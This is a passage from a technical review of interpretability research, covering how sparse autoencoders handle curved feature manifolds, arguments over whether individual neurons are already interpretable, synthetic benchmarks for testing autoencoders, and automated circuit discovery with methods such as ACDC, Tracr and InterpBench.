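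Individual latents responded to limited ranges of each variable, such as particular days on the days manifold. Most SAEs also had latents that responded to the last digit of a year, firing on every tenth year, and others that responded to the decade. These latents may be more than an accident of how the SAEs tiled the years, because a helix combines a repeating part with a steadily advancing one. "Last digit" and "decade" could therefore be a fair description of how the model represents years.

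Comparing SAEs with each other supports the geometric reading more directly. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions of latents from different SAEs, they matched poorly. But the latents' patterns of activity on the points of a given manifold matched closely, as they would if each SAE had divided that manifold in its own way. Sets of latents that look incompatible may therefore represent the same manifold.

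Finding which latents belong together is still difficult. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents with similar directions, which would succeed on the clock face with 24 latents but fail on the one with four, where neighbouring directions are at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a model of which latents fire together or exclude each other:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 otherwise, the first sum runs over all pairs, and hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. Given the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, capture should produce positive couplings, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture.

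In a comparison of five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the groups best, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The method also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The test was small, and Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround until someone builds a tool that treats a manifold as its basic unit.

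### When one manifold takes up the dictionary

Tiling uses up latents that might otherwise represent rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues modeled how serious this could become as SAEs grow. They assumed that each latent serves a single feature, that different features occupy spaces at right angles to each other, and that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). Assigning n latents to a feature reduces the loss on it to n^−β. In the best SAE, each additional latent goes where it lowers the expected loss most.

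If β is larger than α, adding latents to the same feature quickly becomes less useful, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the share of latents that represent a new feature shrinks towards zero. In a simulation with α = 0.5, a single very common manifold with a small β took up about 97 million of an SAE's 100 million latents. The SAE found only 3 million features, even though every feature other than the manifold needed just one latent.

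A plain circle would not cause this effect. For large N, the error with one active latent is close to π²/(3N²), so β is 2. On a manifold with D dimensions, the distance between evenly spread latents shrinks as n^(−1/D) and the squared error as n^(−2/D). With α = 0.5, the error shrinks slowly enough to cause the effect only when D is greater than 4. Days and months are therefore unlikely to cause it, but a variable with many degrees of freedom could.

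Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features. They did find one reason for optimism, which is that when the points in their artificial data varied in distance from the origin as well as in angle, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss levelled off early. The likely reason is that an encoder detects a patch with a threshold. A latent that fires when x extends more than 0.45 in its direction covers 26 degrees on either side at a distance of 0.5 from the origin but 77 degrees at a distance of 2, so it cannot mark out a narrow arc at both distances.

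### Information in the amounts

An SAE can still approximate a manifold, because enough directions can approximate any curve. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that fits the language of directions worse. Small recurrent networks that had to store and reproduce a sequence used magnitude instead of direction to keep track of the items. Researchers call such representations "onion-like" because each item sits in a layer at its own scale.

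A simplified version shows the difficulty. Let each symbol have one direction, and let the network multiply the first symbol's direction by 1, the second's by 0.1 and the third's by 0.01. It then stores the sequence ABC as

d_A + 0.1d_B + 0.01d_C,

and CBA as the same sum with the amounts of A and C exchanged. An SAE with these three directions has the same three latents active for both sequences. The order is in the amounts, which work like the digits of a number: an amount of 1.01 for A means that A stands in the first and third places. A label such as "fires on A" misses this, although someone who knew the code could read the sequence from the exact amounts.

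A high reconstruction score also does not show that an SAE has kept the later symbols. If the directions are at right angles, the first symbol accounts for 99 per cent of the activation's squared length and the first two for 99.99 per cent. An SAE could therefore discard two of the three symbols and still score almost perfectly, even though the network could no longer reproduce the sequence from the reconstruction. The finding shows that training can produce a code in which the size of an activation carries information that directions would carry under the hypothesis. It concerns small recurrent networks, so it does not show that large language models store text in this way.

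### The network's own neurons

An SAE's dictionary comes from a second network, which only approximates the original one. In 2026 several researchers argued that the original network already contains a usable dictionary. Each layer of a transformer includes a block called an MLP, and these researchers call its hidden units neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that the layers pass along. The neurons therefore give a sum of fixed directions, as an SAE does, but the amounts can be negative and the sum equals the MLP's output exactly, apart from any constant term.

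Researchers had largely stopped using individual neurons to explain models because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons of neurons with SAEs wrongly used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all neurons, instead of the neurons' activations. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the output's coordinates lack.

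In their main test, Arora and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B continue sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a singular or plural verb. They ranked the neurons by influence, kept the top ones, set all others to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. Preserving the preference took about a hundredth as many units with neuron activations as with MLP outputs. Public SAEs did somewhat better than neurons when the ranking came from Integrated Gradients, but the gap closed with RelP, the gradient-based method that also did well on Pando's planted trees. With RelP, keeping around 200 neurons preserved nearly the whole preference, and setting only those neurons to their average nearly eliminated it.

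A second test used questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this one, the method selected 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the strength of five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital. Picking neurons by their descriptions favours the ones that make sense, so this test shows only that some of the 257 have readable roles. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

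### Does a neuron have one job?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader version of the claim in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

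Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller models had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

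Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as one job growing into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This example shows why the 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because someone who sees only the final network could count two jobs where someone who knows the neuron's history would see one with an offshoot. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide and says that it depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the count includes.

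*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron, then tested the descriptions. A judge model given only the description distinguished passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A model's simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

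Random text is an easy contrast because even an inexact description like "mentions Colorado" would separate most passages from it. The simulation is a better test because errors in the description affect what the network does, but it covers only the strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that those matter most, and the small effect of removing weak ones supports this claim.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires does not mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated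 concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, which uses averaged gradients to translate a vector inside the model into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients from some positions in the text corrupt this average, and that a corrected version reveals the model's intermediate steps more reliably. The 1 per cent figure may therefore change with a better lens. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap found neurons useful even without perfect readings. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

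### Counting the neurons

Two researchers reacted sceptically to Cammarata's essay, according to newsroomamerica.com (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the work on onion-like representations, called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provides more useful measurements for judging the claim. It applied the 2.9 per cent limit on added loss to 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three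 other families of models that are not mixtures of experts.

The figure from Tigges and colleagues also depends on how they counted. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few small groups of neurons chosen for that token, plus one group that is always on. They removed neurons only from the chosen groups. When inneratom-ai included the always-on group, the same rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 per cent.

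These counts are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, which account only for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The 286,000 neurons preserve nearly everything that a different, larger model predicts about ordinary text. A short list of neurons may be enough to answer a specific question, but length alone would make a complete account of a single token in a large model impractical, even if every neuron in it were easy to describe.

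testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a separate worry, without measurements. Neurons that look tidy on familiar text may behave differently on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Those are the situations in which an auditor would most want an explanation to hold.

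### Tidy neurons on a curved manifold

The findings about neurons are compatible with the findings about manifolds. If 24 neurons each fired for one hour of the day, each would have a single function and an accurate short description, and together they would still trace out a circle. Bhalla and colleagues expected something similar when they compared SAE latents with place cells, brain cells that each fire in one part of an animal's surroundings and jointly represent its location. Three Goodfire researchers, Matthew Kowal, Thomas McGrath and Owen Lewis, co-wrote both the manifold paper and the paper by Tigges and colleagues.

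The two groups also looked at different parts of the model. Bhalla and colleagues studied the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status, while the argument for neurons is about the inside of the MLPs. The same variable could be circular in the residual stream and pass through a set of narrow detectors in the MLPs.

They do disagree about which object should be the basic unit of an explanation, and the answer may differ from one computation to the next. If later layers only look up facts about particular hours, such as when shops open, then 24 descriptions may be all that anyone needs. If they add one time to another, the circle gives a much shorter account, because a single formula covers every case:

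cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ,

with a matching one for the sine. In the language of hourly detectors, the same addition takes 24 × 24 = 576 separate statements, such as "9 a.m. plus three hours is noon". The small modular-addition network that Sharkey and colleagues describe, with its procedure based on Fourier transforms, is a trained example of arithmetic that is easier to state with angles than with a list of cases.

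## Synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders

As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, researchers can measure how well an SAE recovers the true features only where a known dictionary generated the data. Several groups have therefore replaced the network with a formula. They choose directions f₁ to f_m, switch on a few at random for each sample, and add them up:

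x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where most of the amounts a are zero. This turns the linear representation hypothesis into a generator. An SAE's output has the same form, so these are matched tests.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the SAE's reconstruction accounts for, and testers can measure it without a planted answer. To measure recovery, they take each planted direction's highest cosine similarity with any latent's direction, where 1 is a perfect match. A stricter version pairs every latent with a different planted direction before averaging. Testers can also check firing by treating each latent as a detector for the planted feature it matches best and computing its F1 score. These measures can disagree. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the number of active latents that gives the best directions differs from the number that gives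 the most accurate firing.

### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions in each sample. The SAEs had matching settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per sample.

The four designs compared differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps exactly 20 for every sample. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka also requires the early part of the dictionary to reconstruct the sample without the rest.

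When all the features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a similarity above 0.8 to any latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

In a second version, the most common features fired about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common. The most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all firings, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore miss most of the planted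 features without losing much explained variance.

This test is hard even for an SAE that has all the right directions. Suppose every active feature has strength 1. The SAE measures how far the sample extends in each direction. This reading averages 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, but overlap with the other directions adds noise with a standard deviation of about √20/10 = 0.45. Of the roughly 3,180 inactive features, about 40 will have readings above 1 by chance, so only about 7 of the 20 highest readings will belong to active features. TopK's 99.9 per cent therefore shows that it found the directions, but not that the right latents fire on each sample. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows more generally that agreement on the directions does not guarantee agreement on the amounts.

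TopK's success also depends on its settings. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested it on the activations of a tiny network that represents 22 features well in eight dimensions. With four active latents, TopK recovered all 22 in every run. With 13, it had the lowest reconstruction error, 34 times smaller than with four, but recovered the fewest features, only 11 per cent.

### Partly random SAEs on real activations

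Real activations have no known set of correct features, but researchers can still check whether the usual tests distinguish learned latents from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which they kept some parts random. The table shows results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
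|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions stay close to a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder weights, trained directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a single latent can classify texts, for instance by sentiment, and random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces the latents for one city with those for another, for example "Paris" with "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French. In another test, one language model described each latent, and a second used the description to predict which texts would activate that latent. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent for the version that stayed close to its random start.

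Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random versions match trained SAEs, and that passing the usual tests therefore does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The first conclusion is less well supported than the second, because in their own significance tests the trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons and did better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

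An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, not zero, because the editing score averages whether the intended fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same. One random-direction SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the table's random-direction version keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's editing effect.

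The version that does match the trained SAE on editing is only partly random. Training can change its directions, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any vector at right angles to its starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly at right angles to almost any useful direction, so training can still move each latent a long way towards one.

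Partly random TopK SAEs also did well on the real activations, so these tests barely distinguish learned latents from random ones and cannot show whether TopK learned the right directions. They therefore do not support Korznikov and colleagues' inference that TopK succeeded on planted data because the set-up was simple. The researchers present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, which is a fair reading of this evidence.

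### SynthSAEBench

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger generator with 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features fire in each sample. Some fire far more often than others, and some tend to fire together. The generator also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Features with the same parent can't fire together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

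To produce correlated firing, the generator draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets how often the feature fires, and the correlations determine which features tend to fire together. The generator then switches off any feature whose parent in the tree is inactive.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. They also trained a supervised linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true firings as labels, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. The gap is only approximate because the two averages may cover different features. A probe compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and an SAE's encoder can do the same for each latent. So there are encoder weights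 that detect these features accurately, but SAE training does not produce them.

A more flexible encoder did not help. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time:

1. Find the latent whose direction best fits the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Repeat with whatever is left, until the SAE has used its allowed number of latents.

This design had the best reconstruction in the comparison but scored poorly on both directions and firing. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, this design's explained variance rose while its recovery fell. More overlap lowered the explained variance of the other designs.

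This can happen, for example, in the plane with five evenly spaced concepts. When two concepts that are not neighbours are active, Matching Pursuit selects the absent concept between them, and subtracting it leaves no remainder. More overlap between concepts creates more such coincidences, though most are only approximate.

The benchmark is not a fully matched test, because a sum over 4,096 directions cannot express every sum over 16,384. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width deliberately, arguing that language models have more features than any SAE has latents. They acknowledge that a narrow SAE can reduce its error by mixing several features into one latent, and they see avoiding this as the problem to solve. That is reasonable for someone designing SAEs, but the shortage of latents means that training is not the only cause of imperfect scores here.

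But how designs rank on planted data depends partly on how well someone tuned them. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last, with a mean similarity of 0.375 to the planted directions when 100 latents were active, and TopK came first with 0.825. They used different training settings and a different way of matching directions from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include plain TopK in their comparison.

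### Testing the tests with a perfect SAE

Researchers can also use planted features to check the benchmarks they apply to real SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such benchmarks. Chanin recreated three SAEBench tests on SynthSAEBench data and applied them to 35 trained SAEs and a perfect oracle. The oracle is an artificial SAE whose directions are the 4,096 most common planted ones and whose latents fire exactly when the planted features do, with the same strength.

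One test, Spurious Correlation Removal, trains a classifier on examples in which two features always occur together, then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted feature and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. When the test removed ten latents, the usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle, though scores still tended to rise with the quality of an SAE's directions (rank correlation 0.65). When it removed 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so SAEs with better directions tended to score worse.

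The number of latents removed may explain this. The oracle represents the unwanted feature with a single latent, so removing ten also removes nine others. A worse SAE may spread the same feature over several latents, so more of the ten removed represent that feature. If so, the test favours the fragmented descriptions that SAE designers are trying to avoid.

Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether removing latents tied to one category leaves related categories intact. At its usual setting, its scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions (−0.03). When both removal tests removed 500 latents on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, their scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

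Sparse probing, which classifies samples using only a few latents, did much better. For features within the SAE's reach, its scores mostly correlated with the quality of the directions at 0.5 to 0.9. But a mediocre dictionary can still get a near-perfect probing score. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, while the mean similarity between its directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

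The audit also measured noise by running each benchmark five times on the same published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. For probing with one latent, scores from two single runs must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the one with random directions in the earlier table was 0.029, but that comparison is less noisy because it averages over three runs.

Chanin could not check automated descriptions or causal editing in this way, because the planted directions have no meaning in English and no language model uses them. On these two tests, the SAE with directions close to their random starting values scored closest to a trained SAE. It is still unknown whether the tests measure how well an SAE recovers true features.

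### Planting shapes instead of directions

In a synthetic test from their work on manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions of each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each sample is the sum of one random point from each of four shapes. They rescaled the shapes to contribute equally, since otherwise an SAE could treat the small ones as noise.

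They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and between 3 and 25 active at a time. As with Llama's manifolds, they scored each shape by how well a few selected latents reconstructed it. They selected about as many latents as the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so a high score required a compact description. Scores peaked at around four active latents and were lower with fewer or more. With many active latents, the SAEs spread the shapes across redundant groups of latents.

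Curvature alone does not explain the dilution. A circle needs two axes, a sphere three and a torus four, and the 48 shapes together need 126. The space has 128 dimensions, so a linear encoder can in principle read each axis separately. 252 latents, one for each end of each axis, could reconstruct the data almost exactly with at most 16 active at a time. The SAEs with 20 or 25 active latents could have used this solution, but they did not learn it. The training objective rewards low error, which a diluted description can also achieve.

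Even those 252 latents cannot describe the curve itself, because an SAE cannot express a relation between its amounts. These data therefore test both whether the SAE finds the small space in which a shape lies, which its language can express, and whether it describes the curve.

### Planting structure in the data

In all these tests except the one on the tiny network, the designers wrote the activations themselves. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, instead built the structure into a network's training data. They took the structure from percolation theory, a branch of physics that studies how randomly occupied sites on a grid join into clusters. At a critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law, with many small clusters and a few very large ones, and each cluster divides into smaller clusters of a similar form.

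The hierarchy comes from building each cluster step by step. Every point starts as its own group. Connections between neighbouring points then appear in random order, each merging two groups into a larger one. Every group that ever existed, including the single points, gets a random value z. A point's target is the sum of the values of all the groups that contain it, divided by the square root of the number of those groups. The groups are nested as in a taxonomy, where an animal belongs to a breed, a species and a family, and each level contributes to the target.

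Brill and Carlson trained ordinary neural networks to predict the target from a point's position. The networks explained 94 per cent of the variance on a single large cluster and 88 per cent on a dataset with many clusters. Linear probes recovered the group values more accurately from the hidden activations than from the raw inputs. Brill and Carlson did not train SAEs on these networks, but they suggest testing whether such data reproduce known problems, such as broad latents that split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

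Because training determines the form of the activations, this design doesn't give SAEs an advantage by construction, but it also means nobody knows what the right latents are. A method that uses no group values and copies the target of the nearest known point did about as well as the networks, with 94 and 86 per cent. A network could therefore solve the task by memorising neighbourhoods, and a probe might still read the group values from its activations. An SAE that failed to find the planted groups might be describing such a network correctly. The same difficulty arose with the graph network that learned to recognise only houses.

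### Training or geometry?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the main problem lies in how SAEs are designed and trained. SAEs fail even in SynthSAEBench, where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. Those failures therefore can't be due to the hypothesis not holding exactly, which is a common possible explanation for SAE failures on language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* supports this argument by showing theoretically that TopK SAEs do not have a unique solution, and by changing their design and training to bring them much closer to having one.

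Bhalla and colleagues attribute more of the problem to a mismatch between single directions and curved representations. They argue that this mismatch explains the trouble with steering, and also why SAEs learn different dictionaries in different runs and why single latents can be hard to interpret.

Both explanations can be true, since a method can have a poor training procedure and an unsuitable language. Many of the known symptoms fit either one. According to Chanin, an earlier study found that only about 30 per cent of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start. Different runs might divide the same circle in different places, or they might reach different solutions to a problem that has more than one. SynthSAEBench reproduces the gap between SAEs and supervised probes without any curved features, so curvature isn't needed to explain that gap, though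 language models may still have curved features.

A failure on a matched test is more informative than a success. An SAE works on real activations only if its language fits them and its training finds the right description. A matched test guarantees the fit, so the result depends on the training. If training fails under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on activations that fit less well. A success doesn't show whether the language fits real activations. It also doesn't guarantee success on other generators in the same language, as TopK's fall from 99.9 to 43 per cent shows.

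This argument assumes that the test is no harder than the real problem in other respects. Real models have more dimensions than the test, which makes features easier to separate, although Korznikov and colleagues contend that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. In their 100-dimensional space, each planted direction has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Crowding may therefore explain much of the failure in 100 dimensions. SynthSAEBench is a better guide in this respect, though its SAEs have too few latents for all the planted features.

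Neither kind of planted data can show what form real activations take, because the designers chose the form of the planted data. Bhalla and colleagues say they do not claim that neural networks follow their mixture of shapes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear and that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation. The evidence for curved variables, such as the circle of weekdays, comes from Llama's own activations and covers only a few concepts.

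If the two accounts predict different things about real SAEs, planted data could still help decide between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building generators under several hypotheses and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. The comparison would need to include the latents' directions as well as which latents fire together, because seven mutually exclusive features, one for each day of the week, produce the same firing pattern as seven latents that divide a circle between them. In SynthSAEBench, mutually exclusive features have nearly perpendicular directions, while on an evenly spaced circle neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three apart have one of −0.90.

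## Circuits made of heads, neurons and edges

An SAE describes the activation at one point in a network, while a circuit describes how activity at one point affects activity at another. Researchers usually look for the smallest set of parts and connections that still carries out a task.

The main parts of a transformer are attention heads and MLP blocks. Both read from the residual stream, which holds a running total for each word, and add their results to it. An attention head moves information between words. It computes a query for the current word and a key for each word so far, and gives the most weight to words whose keys match the query. It then adds a weighted average of the words' values, which represent their content, to the current word's total. An MLP block works on one word at a time.

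Any part of the model can use the output of any earlier part, so researchers draw an edge from each part to every later one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. A circuit is a subset of these edges.

To test a circuit, researchers run the network but replace the values on the edges outside the circuit, then check whether the output is preserved. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the value from a different input, which is called a swap. For instance, given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small assigns more probability to endings above 17. The swapped values come from similar sentences that don't produce this preference. Conmy and colleagues favour swaps because zeros and averages can put a network into a state that no real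 input produces. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit research, warns that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods.

The full graph always passes this test, so the language always contains a faithful circuit. When the language fits the model poorly, the circuit either has too many edges to read or is a short list of parts that omits what each part computes.

### Automatic discovery with ACDC

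Researchers used to find circuits by hand, one replacement at a time. Conmy and colleagues automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the full graph G as the candidate circuit H, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output and take each incoming edge in turn.
3. Swap the value on that edge. If D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ, delete the edge for good.
4. Move back to the earlier parts and repeat until none remain.

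D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the candidate's output probabilities are from the full model's. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding parts that lower the score of the right answer. In indirect object identification, the most studied circuit task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". ACDC found the heads that lower the score of "Mary" only at very small thresholds.

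Redundant parts cause a different problem. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the answer alone. ACDC deletes the edge from whichever head it checks first, because the other head still supplies the answer, and then keeps the edge from the second. The result depends on the order of checking, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their tasks. Keeping both edges would also be an inadequate description, because a list of parts cannot express that either head is enough.

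Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, measure such effects with an interaction term. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the effects of replacing each edge alone and δ₁₂ is the effect of replacing both, the interaction is

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

If two heads are redundant, δ₁ and δ₂ are zero and I contains the whole effect. Scoring edges separately misses such joint effects, as does scoring inputs separately.

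Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC mainly against circuits found by hand, which they acknowledge probably contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Planted circuits avoid this problem.

### Circuits that a compiler writes

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a language for transformer-like operations, into working transformers. One of its example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr compiles the marking step into an MLP block and the averaging step into an attention head.

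The compiler also gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others. In this example the stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction. Most weights are zero, and some blocks do nothing. Lindner and colleagues made variables overlap by training a projection that squeezed the stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, but blocks that had been entirely zero stayed that way.

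On two compiled models, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly on both when it swapped in activations from another input. Swapping probably works poorly because the two inputs share some information, such as the positions of their symbols, so the swap leaves the edges that carry it unchanged and ACDC deletes them.

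In *TracrBench*, a collection of 121 compiled programs, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) accept that success on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones, but argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. On that view, compiled models are good for testing methods but not for developing them. ACDC with swaps fits this argument poorly, because it did well on GPT-2 Small and badly on Tracr, so a method's failure on a compiled model may only reflect how unusual the model is.

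### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted models with known circuits whose weights look more like those of ordinary networks. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow Tracr programs. The last follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Each new transformer starts from random weights, and its designers decide beforehand which of its heads and MLP blocks will play which role in the planted circuit. Training then combines three losses:

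- The interchange loss swaps one variable in the compiled model and the matching parts in the new model, using the same pair of inputs, and penalises any difference between the two outputs.
- The strictness loss swaps a part of the new model that has no role in the circuit, and penalises any departure from the correct output.
- The behaviour loss makes no swap and penalises wrong outputs.

The strictness loss is the new element. Without it, one spare head could add a number to the output while another subtracts the same number. The model would pass the other two checks, but swapping either head would change its answers. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained without this loss had parts outside the planted circuit that influenced the output. In models trained with it, swapping an outside part hardly ever changed the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap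 gave the right result every time on validation data.

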